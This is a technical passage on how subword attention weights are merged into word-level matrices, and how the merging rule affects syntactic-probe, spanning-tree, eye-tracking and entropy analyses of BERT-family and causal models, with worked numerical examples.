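| maximum | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.78 |
| first piece | 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.78 |
| last piece's row, summed columns | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | 1.00 |

Sum-sum adds both rows and columns, so the matrix still totals 4, the number of pieces, whereas under sum-mean it totals 3, the number of words. A split word's row is its sum-mean row multiplied by the number of pieces in the word, so each word attends most to the same word under both rules. The choice of rule matters only when an analyst compares or adds weights from different rows. Htut and colleagues apply sum-sum when they merge units where the treebank and the tokenizer divide the text differently.

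Mean-mean averages both rows and columns. It preserves evenness. For example, if every weight in the piece matrix is 0.25, every weight in the word matrix is also 0.25. Row totals fall below 1 whenever an attended word is split, so the analyst has to rescale a row before treating it as a distribution.

The maximum keeps the largest weight between any piece of one word and any piece of the other. This makes sense if a head connects two words through a single pair of pieces, for example by attending from a verb's ending to a noun's stem. However, a word with more pieces has more chances of a high weight, so the maximum also favors split words, though less than the sum does. The total of 1.00 in the row for "tokenizer" is a coincidence. The result also depends on whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging the heads. Suppose one head puts 0.40 and 0 on a word's two pieces, and another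 puts 0 and 0.40. Taking the maximum in each head and then averaging gives 0.40, but averaging first gives 0.20. With the sum-mean rule, both orders give the same result. Tang and colleagues mention a maximum that made alignments worse, but they took it over attention heads, so their finding doesn't apply to pieces.

Keeping only first pieces leaves only weights that the model computed, but it discards every weight to or from a later piece. In the example, it discards half of the attention from "token" and the entire row for "##izer".

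### Rows in a causal model

In a causal model, only the last piece of a split word can draw on the whole word, which makes the average of the rows harder to interpret. With the same scores as before and a causal mask, the first three rows of the example become:

| attending piece | the | token | ##izer | works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| token | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| ##izer | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |

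Averaging the rows for "token" and "##izer" gives "tokenizer" a weight of 0.40 on "the". Using only the row for "##izer" gives 0.125. Most of the 0.40 comes from the row for "token", which reflects how the model processes "the token" without information from "##izer".

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl use the row of a word's last piece and sum the columns of each attended word's pieces. When they compare two versions of a model on the phrase "formula for methane", they take the attention from "methane" to be the attention from its last piece, "hane". They argue that in a causal model each piece's output serves to predict the next piece, so a segment's output should help to predict the next segment, and only the last piece's output does this.

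The argument is convincing for next-word prediction, but the last row can miss links that a head makes. For example, a head that always attends to the previous piece puts all its weight on "the" at "token", and all its weight on "token" at "##izer". The last row therefore contains no attention to "the", although the head links every unsplit word to the word before it. Averaging the rows keeps the link, giving "the" a weight of 0.50, but weakens it as the number of pieces grows. In a word of five pieces, the same head would give the previous word only 0.20.

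Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, apply the sum-mean rule to causal models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They use the resulting weights to predict brain activity and how often readers' eyes jump back from one word to an earlier one. A reader whose eyes jump back from "tokenizer" has usually seen the whole word, so the last piece's row might match the reader's situation more closely than the average does. In general, the last row suits questions about what a causal model does with a complete word, and the average suits questions about whether a head connects two words at any point. The two differ only for split words, so computing both takes little extra computation.

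### Attention among a word's own pieces

The weights between "token" and "##izer" end up on the diagonal of the word matrix. The entry for "tokenizer" is

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.10}{2} = 0.65.$$

Of the 0.65 on the diagonal for "tokenizer", 0.10 is attention from a piece to itself and 0.55 is attention from one piece to the other. For an unsplit word such as "works", the diagonal value, here 0.20, contains only attention from a piece to itself. The higher value for "tokenizer" is therefore not evidence that the head isolates it from its context more than it does "works".

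This problem is especially likely with some BERT heads. Clark and colleagues found that most heads put little attention on the current piece, but four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous piece on average, and five put more than half on the next. These heads connect neighboring words when the words are unsplit, but when a word is split, some of this attention stays inside it and looks like self-attention in the word-level matrix.

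This attention carries information as well as noise. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tests its effect by intervening on pairs of artificially split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The experiment takes the layer 1 attention output at "or" from one word and inserts it while the model processes the other. By layer 30, the last piece's representation had moved 50.8% of the way towards its representation in the word that supplied the output. The same intervention on 1,000 sequences of two whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6.2% of the gap. Because the members of a pair differ only in their first piece, the inserted output must carry information about that piece. The experiment replaces the output of all heads in the layer at once, so it can't show which heads carry this information.

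Many analyses leave out the diagonal because they concern relations between different words. Wu and colleagues keep only the entries below it, which gives 7,421 word pairs in 148 sentences. Leaving out the diagonal doesn't change the order of the remaining weights in a row, so the most-attended other word stays the same. But it does affect comparisons between rows. In the example, the remaining weights sum to 0.90 for "the", 0.80 for "works", and only 0.35 for "tokenizer". A split word can thus seem only weakly connected to the rest of the sentence because much of its attention goes to its own pieces.

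Rescaling each row to sum to 1 removes this difference, and "tokenizer" then has weights of 0.43 on "the" and 0.57 on "works". It also discards how much attention left the word, so the analyst should keep the diagonal as a separate measurement. Deleting the diagonal of the piece matrix instead would remove only the weight of 0.10 from each "tokenizer" piece to itself, and the weights of 0.50 and 0.60 between the two pieces would still end up on the word diagonal.

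### Special pieces and the order of rescaling

BERT puts a special separator piece at the end of each segment. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separators. In a text of 128 pieces with two separators, evenly spread attention would give the two together about 1/64. If the analyst deletes the separator columns without rescaling, the rows in those layers sum to less than half on average.

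An analyst who does rescale can do so before or after merging the pieces, and for split words the order can change the result. Suppose a word has two pieces with these weights:

| attending piece | separator | word A | word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| second | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Averaging the rows first gives 0.50 on the separator, 0.19 on A and 0.31 on B. Deleting the separator and rescaling then gives 0.38 on A and 0.62 on B, so the word attends most to B. If we instead delete the separator and rescale each piece's row before averaging, the first piece has 0.80 on A and 0.20 on B, and the second has 0.33 and 0.67. Their average is 0.57 and 0.43, so the word attends most to A. Rescaling first weights each piece equally, even if it puts almost no attention on words. The analyst faces the same choice when removing attention within words.

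Merging first is usually the better option. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply at that position. They found that from layer 5 on, changing attention to the separators has little effect on BERT's output. If they are right, the first piece's row mostly shows an inactive head, and its small weights on A and B should count less than the second piece's. When they looked for the most-attended other word, they ignored the special pieces, and for most heads this made no significant difference to accuracy. That result is reassuring for tests that use only the most-attended word, but it doesn't extend to measures that use the size of the weights.

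In causal models, much of the attention can go to the beginning of the text. Wu and colleagues remove this attention before comparing two models' attention distributions, because it can dominate the comparison without reflecting any relation between words. If the tokenizer adds no special piece at the start, the first position holds all or part of a real word. Excluding the whole word would then also remove genuine links to it, while excluding only its first piece would mean the word's column covers only some of its pieces.

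## Syntactic relations read from word-level attention

Researchers can compare a word-level attention matrix directly with a dependency parse. The main studies appeared between 2019 and 2023 and examined BERT or its close relatives. These models are small and old by current standards, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. The studies are still good test cases for merging subwords, because they score the match with the parse in several ways. Some scores compare weights within a row, while others compare weights from different rows. Each study generally used one merging rule, so we have to derive how another rule could have changed the results.

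### The most-attended word

In the simplest test, a head's prediction for the governor of a word $u$ is the other word on which $u$ places the most weight:

$$\hat g(u) = \arg\max_{v \neq u} W_{uv}.$$

For direct objects, for example, accuracy is the percentage that attend most to their verb. One can also test the reverse, whether the governor attends most to the dependent.

Summing a split word's rows instead of averaging them cannot change this prediction, because it scales every entry in the row by the same factor. The choice between summing and averaging columns can change it, as it did for "works" in the earlier example, because the sum multiplies each candidate's mean weight by that candidate's number of pieces.

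However, replacing the sum with the mean, the maximum or a single piece can change only the predictions that point to a split word under the sum. An unsplit word has a single column, so its weight is the same under every rule, while the weight of a split word can only stay the same or fall. An unsplit word that has the highest weight under the sum therefore still has it under the other rules. The percentage of predictions that point to a split word under the sum is thus an upper limit on the change in accuracy.

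Even those predictions are safe if the head is focused enough. If a word with $n$ pieces receives a total weight of $s$, its mean weight is $s/n$, and no other word can have more than $1-s$. The word is certain to win under the mean as well if

$$\frac{s}{n} > 1 - s, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For a word of two pieces, the total weight has to exceed two thirds, and for a word of three pieces, three quarters.

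### BERT on newspaper text

Clark and colleagues ran this test on the 144 heads of BERT-base, using Wall Street Journal text with Stanford dependencies. For each relation, they compared the best head with a positional baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the baseline picks the word two places left of the object, which is correct for "win the lottery" but not for "win lotteries".

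| relation | best head (%) | baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| passive auxiliary | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| all relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Several heads thus match one relation closely, but no head comes close to parsing whole sentences.

The column rule can distort results even at a split rate of about 8%, because a split word can attract predictions from every other word in its sentence. If splits were independent, a 20-word sentence would have a $1 - 0.92^{20}$, or about 81%, chance of containing at least one. Real splits probably cluster in sentences with unusual names or technical terms, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

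The choice of column rule doesn't threaten the result for direct objects, but it could matter for relations with a small lead over the baseline. Suppose, as an upper limit, that 8% of the predictions for direct objects pointed to split words, and that all of them were right under the sum and wrong under the mean. Accuracy would fall from 86.8% to 78.8%, still nearly twice the baseline. The same loss would reduce the score for subjects to 50.5%, only five points above the baseline. For nouns that modify nouns, the lead is only 0.2 points, so even a tiny change could reverse it.

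One relation in the table, the object of a preposition, may also depend on the row rule. Clark and colleagues report that the dependent attends to its governor in every relation they list except this one, where the preposition attends to the noun. Their description of the method does not specify how they scored this direction. If they took each preposition and found its most-attended word, they compared weights within one row, and the row rule would not matter. If they instead took each noun and found the word that attends to it most, they compared weights from different rows, and summing the rows would have favored split words over prepositions, which are nearly always single pieces.

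They used a similar test for coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. The test measures how often the main word of an expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression with the same referent. The best head was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that picks an earlier expression with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system. The head's accuracy was 73% for names, 64% for pronouns and 58% for other noun phrases.

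The column rule may well matter more here than for syntax. Many of the possible antecedents are names, which tokenizers often split, and summing gives a long name an advantage whether or not it is correct. Reporting accuracy separately for split and unsplit antecedents would show how much of the 65% is due to this advantage.

### Spanning trees

Htut and colleagues applied the most-attended-word test to BERT-large and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They used English sentences from Universal Dependencies and counted a link as correct regardless of its direction. On direct objects, uncased BERT reached 86.4% and RoBERTa 69.3%, compared with 40.5% for a positional baseline and 12.9% for BERT with random weights.

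Their rule of summing both rows and columns could have affected these scores only through the columns. BERT and RoBERTa use different tokenizers, so they may have benefited to different degrees, but they differ in other ways too. Cased BERT reached 77.4%, nine points below uncased BERT, and the two versions also differ in vocabulary and training. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is therefore weak evidence about how well either architecture represents objects.

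Their second method builds a complete tree. It treats each attention weight as the score of a possible link from the attending word to the attended word, and takes the root of the sentence from the treebank. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score in which every word except the root has exactly one incoming link.

The row rule matters for this method. The possible incoming links of a word are the weights in its column, and each comes from a different row. Summing the rows of a split word doubles or triples all the links that start from it, so it tends to acquire more dependents. For example, suppose that a second head has the following word-level weights for "the tokenizer works" under the sum-mean rule:

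| attending word | the | tokenizer | works |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| tokenizer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| works | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

"Tokenizer" has two pieces, so summing its rows instead of averaging them turns the middle row into 0.60, 1.00 and 0.40. The most-attended other word is the same for every row under both rules. With "works" as the root, there are three possible trees:

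| tree | total, rows averaged | total, rows summed |
|---|---|---|
| works → tokenizer, works → the | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| works → tokenizer → the | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| works → the → tokenizer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Averaging selects the first tree, in which one of the two links is wrong. Summing selects the second tree, which is the correct parse. Changing the row rule from averaging to summing raises this head's score from 50% to 100%, with the same model and sentence. In another sentence, the same change could just as easily lower it.

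The column rule has less effect on these trees. Averaging the columns instead of summing them divides the weights of all possible links into a word by the same number, so the strongest link stays the strongest. The tree can change only if the strongest links form a loop and the algorithm has to replace one of them. The tree is therefore sensitive mainly to the row rule, unlike the choice of most-attended word, which is sensitive to the column rule.

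RoBERTa came last among the trained models in the first test, but it outperformed the others on four common relations when Htut and colleagues used trees. Summing the rows may have contributed to this reversal, because it gives extra weight to different words under RoBERTa's tokenizer than under BERT's. But the methods also differ in other ways, such as whether the links must form a tree. Repeating the analysis with averaged rows would show how much of the reversal remains. For whole trees, none of the models was much better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbor, even though the models had the advantage of being given the root.

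### Korean, Finnish and other languages

We can learn little about heavy splitting from studies of English. In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) tested multilingual BERT on nine languages. They first adapted the treebank annotation to patterns they had seen in BERT, for example by making the verb "is" the root of "cat is an animal". For each relation, they then chose up to four attention heads, averaged their matrices and looked for the most-attended word.

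Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, built spanning trees from single heads of multilingual BERT for 18 languages. Their baseline links every word to its neighbors. Both studies evaluated their methods on parallel treebanks, which contain translations of the same sentences. These are the scores for five of the languages:

| language | relations, up to four heads (%) | baseline (%) | tree links, best head (%) | baseline (%) |
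|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2 | 52.8 | 47 | 36 |
| Finnish | 77.0 | 55.6 | 48 | 42 |
| Turkish | 68.0 | 60.0 | 55 | 52 |
| Japanese | 69.5 | 56.9 | 45 | 43 |
| Korean | 32.4 | 41.8 | 64 | 55 |

In the first study, Korean is more than nine points below its baseline. The tokenizer splits many Korean words, but this alone cannot explain the result, because it also splits many Finnish words, and Finnish is more than 21 points above its baseline, with the highest accuracy of the nine languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues noticed that verb-final languages did worse on average and suggested that multilingual BERT had seen less text in them.

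In the second study, Korean has the highest score of all 18 languages, nine points above its baseline, which is also the highest. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that related content words are more often adjacent in languages with rich word endings because fewer function words separate them.

The two Korean results may differ for several reasons. Limisiewicz and colleagues selected the Korean heads on one treebank and tested them on another, so differences in annotation may have led them to the wrong heads. Ravishankar and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads on the same sentences they used for testing, so their scores are somewhat optimistic. The studies also measure different things. Only one of the two results supports the conclusion that multilingual BERT's attention does not reflect Korean syntax.

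It is also unclear how Limisiewicz and colleagues merged the pieces, because their paper does not state a rule. Their code adapts the extraction script from *attention analysis*, the repository for the study by Clark and colleagues. That script has a `--word_level` option that applies the sum-mean rule, but the example command in tomlimi's *BERTHeadEnsembles*, the repository for the multilingual study, omits it. The later scripts take sentences divided into word pieces as input, so they may merge the pieces themselves, under a rule that the documentation does not describe.

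Whether they summed or averaged the rows makes no difference to the accuracies in the table. This holds even when several heads are averaged, because each word has the same number of pieces in every head. The column rule matters, and the diagonal might too. As written, their formula picks the largest weight in the row without excluding the word itself. If the code does the same, it would often pick the word itself when that word's pieces attend to each other, and this would count as an error. Heavily split languages would be affected most.

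They also built trees, and the unknown row rule could have affected them. For each relation, they combined attention from the dependent to the governor with attention in the opposite direction, so every link depends on weights from two different rows. The Korean trees had 28.8% of links right, compared with 49.3% for a simple branching baseline, and the Turkish trees had 29.3%, compared with 38.8%. The Finnish trees again beat their baseline, with 45.8% compared with 35.5%.

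### Scores that use both directions

A head can link two words through attention in either direction, so some scores use both. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, predict the governor of $u$ as

$$\hat g(u) = \arg\max_{v \neq u} \, \max(W_{uv}, W_{vu}).$$

They merge pieces with the sum-mean rule. The first weight comes from the row of $u$ and the second from the row of $v$. Summing the rows instead of averaging them would multiply the first weight by $n_u$ and the second by $n_v$, which can change the prediction.

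The second head from the tree example shows this. For "the", the larger of the two weights is 0.30 with "tokenizer" and 0.40 with "works", so the head wrongly predicts "works". If we sum the rows, the weight from "tokenizer" to "the" rises to 0.60 and the prediction becomes "tokenizer", which is correct. But the prediction for "tokenizer" then changes from "works", which is correct, to "the". The head gets one of the two words right under either rule, but it looks like a determiner head when the rows are summed and a subject head otherwise. This matters because Chen and colleagues select the best head for each relation before computing the overall score.

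Their main result comes from training BERT-base from scratch. The score rose abruptly as the model's loss dropped steeply, and soon afterwards the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The row rule is unlikely to have produced the abrupt rise, because every checkpoint used the same tokenizer and test sentences, so the number of pieces in each word stayed the same. But the rule could have affected the height of the curve and the choice of heads.

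The trained probe of Clark and colleagues also uses both directions. A version with a fixed vector for each word as additional input found the right governor 77% of the time. Training does not remove the dependence on the row rule, because a simple probe learns one pair of coefficients per attention head and so cannot correct for a factor that varies from word to word. The version with word vectors can adjust its coefficients to the words involved, so it may learn part of the correction.

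Ravishankar and colleagues, who use the sum-mean rule, multiply the two directions and build their trees from $W_{uv}W_{vu}$. We can compare the scores by supposing that a head has no preferences at all and spreads its attention evenly over a text of $N$ pieces. Each piece-level weight is then $1/N$, and the word-level values depend only on the number of pieces:

| score | values compared | sum-mean rule | rows and columns summed |
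|---|---|---|---|
| most-attended word | $W_{uv}$ for different $v$ | $n_v/N$ | $n_u n_v/N$ |
| tree with links from attending to attended word | $W_{uv}$ for different $u$ | $n_v/N$ | $n_u n_v/N$ |
| larger of the two directions | $\max(W_{uv}, W_{vu})$ | $\max(n_u, n_v)/N$ | $n_u n_v/N$ |
| product of the two directions | $W_{uv}W_{vu}$ | $n_u n_v/N^2$ | $n_u^2 n_v^2/N^2$ |

In the first row of the table, the attended word $v$ varies, so both rules favor split words. In the second, the attending word $u$ varies. All possible governors of a word then get the same score under the sum-mean rule, but summing the rows favors split governors. The last two scores favor split words under both rules, and the product does so more strongly if we sum the rows. A head that attends evenly can therefore appear to favor some words over others. A positional baseline does not correct for this because it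 ignores the number of pieces. A better control would keep each sentence's division into pieces and replace the attention weights with even ones.

### Event arguments

The same scoring problems arise in studies of semantic relations. In *BERTering RAMS*, Gangal and Hovy (2020) tested whether BERT's attention heads link an event to its participants. The RAMS dataset marks a trigger word for each event and the words that fill roles such as attacker, victim or place. In one passage, the trigger is "capitulation" and the place is "Syria". They merged subword pieces with the sum-mean rule and chose the best head for each of the 15 most frequent roles.

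Accuracy ranged from 17.77% for places to 51.61% for communicators. The abstract gives 51.61% for artifacts, but the results tables give 50.42%. Picking a random word from the trigger's sentence would be right 6% to 9% of the time. A trained combination of all heads did better on 12 of the 15 roles and reached 68.29% for victims.

For 12 roles, the trigger attends to the participant in the best head, so the candidates are columns and the column rule matters. For origins, attackers and artifacts, the participant attends to the trigger in the best head. The candidates are then rows, and summing the rows of a three-piece name would give it three times its average weight. Gangal and Hovy rescale these weights to sum to 1, but this divides all candidates by the same total, so the effect remains. The trained combination includes both kinds of attention, so it depends on both the row and column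 rules.

Summing columns may also have influenced one of Gangal and Hovy's controls. To test whether the heads rely on familiar associations, such as Russia being a likely place, they replaced the participants with random strings of the same length. The trained combination was robust to this change, while single heads were more sensitive. They note that BERT probably splits random strings into more pieces than real words. Each additional piece adds weight to the sum, so a head may still find the participant partly because its replacement has more pieces. Replacements with the same number of pieces as the original words would have avoided this problem.

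### Token identity and the use of attention

All of these tests assume that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in the layer under study. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that this assumption fails. They wanted to use attention to study how models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They traced the vectors through the layers and found that each one soon became a mixture of several positions. By the middle layers, its similarity to the original embedding had dropped substantially. The attention maps also still looked linguistically structured when they shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. They conclude that attention patterns are not stable relations between words.

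The first finding matters for the BERT results because the best heads in the study by Clark and colleagues include one in layer 8 for direct objects and one in layer 9 for objects of prepositions, both well past the middle of the 12-layer model. If the vector at "tokenizer" also contains information about "the", attention to that position is not purely attention to "tokenizer". Merging subword pieces into words does not fix this, because information also mixes across word boundaries.

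But a vector can move far from its original embedding and still represent the same word. For example, adding "plural, object of 'eat'" to the vector for "apples" makes it less similar to the embedding, but it still represents "apples". Similarity to the embedding cannot distinguish added information from a loss of identity. A better test would be whether the word is still easier to recover from its own position than from neighboring ones. Abdelhalim and colleagues also give no figures for their attention experiments, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

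The finding about perturbed maps is a good argument against judging attention by eye, but a weaker one against the scores in this literature, which compare attention with a parse and with a baseline. Attention finds 86.8% of direct objects where a positional rule finds 40.0%, which it would not do if it merely looked structured. Htut and colleagues also found that BERT with random weights did far worse than the trained model. To undermine these results, a critic would have to show that accuracy stays high after the perturbation.

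The objection is stronger when applied to how the model uses its attention, because a head can match a relation without the model needing that match to process grammar. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged attention between syntactically related words. After 100,000 steps, the model's accuracy on BLiMP was 67%, compared with 74% for a model trained normally. This suggests that such attention, or something closely tied to it, helps a model learn grammar.

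However, encouraging the same attention throughout training left BLiMP accuracy at 74% and made the model considerably worse at predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the parse score and BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. A higher parse score is therefore poor evidence that one model handles grammar better than another, even if both use the same tokenizer and merging rule.

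## Attention totals, entropy and flow across layers

Comparing attention with a parse requires a weight for every pair of words. Many other studies summarize the matrix further by measuring the total attention a word receives, how widely its own attention spreads, or how attention accumulates over several layers. Split words can distort all of these measurements, even under the sum-mean rule.

### Attention received

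The attention that a piece receives is the average of its column in the attention matrix. Over a text of $n$ pieces, these averages add up to 1. If attention is uniform, each piece receives $1/n$, so a word with $k$ pieces receives $k/n$. This is the same piece-count bias that affected the syntax scores.

An analyst can keep the sum, divide it by $k$, or divide it by the even share $k/n$. For the earlier example "the tokenizer works", where the tokenizer splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "##izer", the results are:

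| measure | the | tokenizer | works |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| sum divided by $k$ | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| sum divided by $k/n$ | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The sum is the share of the head's attention that went to the word. "Tokenizer" has more than twice the share of "works", but by the ratio in the last row, that is only 12% more than it would get from even attention. Within one text, the last two measures rank words in the same order, because $n$ is the same for every word. They can differ between texts of different lengths. Under even attention, a piece receives 0.10 in a text of ten pieces and 0.01 in a text of a hundred, while the ratio is 1 in both.

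In a causal model, each piece attends only to itself and earlier pieces, so the even share is not $k/n$. In a text of four pieces, even attention gives column averages of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The analyst can find the right baseline for any model by replacing the weights with even ones, keeping the mask and running the same conversion.

None of these measures separates attention within a word from attention between words. Of the 0.56 that "tokenizer" receives, 0.325 comes from its own pieces. If we count only attention from other words' pieces, the average weight per attended piece is 0.22 for "the", 0.235 for "tokenizer" and 0.27 for "works", so "tokenizer" no longer ranks first.

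### Comparisons with human reading

Piece counts matter most when researchers compare attention with eye movements. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, summarize evidence that readers look longer at rare words and long words. Tokenizers also tend to split these words, so a correlation between summed attention and reading time can arise from piece counts alone.

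Suppose that readers spend 180, 220, 300, 410 and 200 milliseconds on five words with 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1 pieces. If a head attends equally to every piece, the words' summed attention is in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 3 : 1. The Spearman (rank) correlation between summed attention and reading time is 0.89, although the head contains no information about the words. If we average over the pieces instead, all five words have the same value and the correlation is undefined.

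Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, compared 31 variants of bidirectional models with six eye-tracking datasets. For each subword piece, they averaged the attention received over all heads and rows of a layer. They then averaged these values across the pieces of each split word and rescaled the word values in each sentence to sum to 1. In the first layer of uncased BERT, the correlation with total looking time ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the dataset. Adding up pieces cannot explain these correlations, because the study averaged them instead.

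Sentence length may explain part of these correlations, however. Bensemann and colleagues also rescaled the looking times within each sentence and then pooled all the words of a text. The average share of both attention and looking time is then 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word sentence. Attention spread evenly over each sentence would therefore correlate with looking time across sentences of different lengths. When they rescaled over paragraphs instead, many of the correlations became much weaker. They relate this to an earlier finding that attention matches human behavior less well in longer texts, but we would also expect it if sentence length had driven part of the original result.

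Sentence length cannot explain differences between models on the same dataset. On the Provo corpus, a collection of short English passages, the correlation was 0.71 for uncased BERT and 0.52 for RoBERTa. Bensemann and colleagues attribute such gaps to training, since the two models have the same architecture. But their tokenizers also differ, and the average over a word's pieces depends on where the tokenizer splits the word. Repeating the comparison on words that both tokenizers keep whole would show how much of the gap remains.

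In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) take the maximum over a word's pieces. When attention is spread evenly, the maximum doesn't depend on the number of pieces, but with real weights it still favors split words. If each piece's score were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum for $k$ pieces would be $k/(k+1)$, or 0.50 for one piece, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three.

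In ZuCo, a dataset of eye movements from 12 native English speakers, average attention in BERT's last layer had little or no correlation with looking times. Attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network and calculates how much can pass through all the layers, had much higher correlations. When people read film reviews to judge their sentiment, however, the highest correlations came from a list of word frequencies and the E-Z Reader, a traditional model of eye movements, neither of which uses attention weights. Attention flow also had correlations of only 0.16 among nouns and 0.12 among proper nouns, while the E-Z Reader was consistent across word classes. Much of the overall match between attention flow and reading could therefore come from broad differences between types of words, such as short function words and long names.

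Mouratidi and Poesio controlled for some of these differences. They also took the maximum over pieces and used ZuCo, but they compared BERT with Llama 3.1-8B, a causal model. In normal reading, the correlation between raw attention and eye movements reached 0.69 in BERT's first layer and 0.40 in Llama's second. They then predicted the eye movements from word length, frequency, surprisal (how unexpected the model finds a word) and whether it was a function word. Adding raw attention improved the predictions for both models.

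This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but the regressions did not include the number of pieces. Word length is an imperfect substitute, because one eight-letter word may be a single piece and another three. Adding piece count as a predictor would be an easy test. Llama's lower score may also be partly due to position, since early words in a causal model receive attention from more pieces. Mouratidi and Poesio correct attention flow for this advantage but describe no such correction for raw attention.

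### Attention per character

In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) used characters instead of words as units. They recorded the gaze of 25 software developers answering questions about programs in Python, C++ and C#, and compared it with the attention of three causal models. For each piece, they averaged the attention it received, leaving out the zeros for earlier pieces, which can't attend to it. They then divided the average equally among the piece's characters. Leaving out the zeros reduces the disadvantage of late pieces but doesn't remove it. In a text of four pieces, evenly spread attention would still give averages from 0.52 for the first piece to 0.25 for the last.

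Spreading the earlier column averages this way gives each character 0.063 in "the", 0.061 in "token", 0.064 in "##izer" (not counting the "##") and 0.050 in "works". No weight is lost, so the characters of "tokenizer" still add up to 0.56. Characters are also a common unit for models with different tokenizers and for gaze positions on a screen.

The procedure corrects for word length but leaves the piece-count bias. Under even attention, a word of $L$ characters and $k$ pieces receives $k/(nL)$ per character on average, so a nine-letter word in three pieces gets three times as much per character as a nine-letter word in one piece. In code, the procedure gives high values to brackets and other one-character pieces.

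The average correlation with the developers' gaze was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J. Paltenghi and colleagues point out that GPT-J's training text was mostly ordinary language, while the other two are code models. Part of the gap could come from tokenization, because a tokenizer that splits indentation into single spaces gives each space a full token's share.

They also used attention to predict which line a developer would look at next. They summed the weights of all the pieces in a line, so lines with more pieces score higher even when attention is spread evenly. One baseline gives every earlier position the same weight, which measures how well this advantage alone predicts the next line. Their best method, which tracks how attention moves from one layer to the next, outperformed this and every other baseline, so the number of pieces in a line cannot fully explain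 its performance. On average, 47% of the three lines it ranked highest were also among the developer's top three, compared with 42.3% for predictions from another developer's session.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a piece spreads its attention. For a row with weights $a_j$, it is

$$H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j,$$

measured in bits. It is 0 if all the weight is on one piece and $\log_2 n$ if the weight is even over $n$ pieces.

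Merging columns can only lower the entropy. Let $s_v$ be the total weight on word $v$, and let $p_j = a_j / s_v$ be the share of that total on piece $j$. Since $\log_2 a_j = \log_2 s_v + \log_2 p_j$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(a) = H(s) + \sum_v s_v H_v, \qquad H_v = -\sum_{j \in v} p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy over words, and $H_v$ is the entropy within word $v$. Merging removes the within-word entropy. In the row for "works", the weights are 0.36 on "the", 0.22 on each of the two pieces of "tokenizer" and 0.20 on "works", which gives an entropy of 1.96 bits. The word-level weights of 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20 give 1.52 bits. The difference is 0.44 bits, because "tokenizer" has 0.44 of the weight and an even split between two pieces has an entropy of 1 bit.

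Averaging rows has the opposite effect. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, and the two are equal only if the rows are identical. After we merge the columns, the rows for "token" and "##izer" have entropies of 1.37 and 1.16 bits, which average 1.26, while the averaged row has an entropy of 1.28 bits. The increase is small because the two rows are similar. It is much larger for a head that always attends to the previous piece. Each of the two rows then has an entropy of 0, but the averaged row is split evenly between "the" and "tokenizer" and has an entropy of 1 bit. Averaging therefore makes a perfectly focused head appear to divide its attention at every split word.

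The maximum entropy also changes. Even attention over the four pieces gives word-level weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.50 bits. The maximum for three words is 1.58 bits, so the head seems to have a slight preference. To avoid this, the analyst can measure how far the weights differ from the even shares $n_v/n$, where $n_v$ is the number of pieces in word $v$:

$$D = \sum_v s_v \log_2 \frac{s_v}{n_v/n}.$$

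This is 0 for even attention, no matter how the tokenizer splits the words. For a causal model, $n$ is the number of pieces visible to the attending piece, and $n_v$ counts only the visible pieces of each word.

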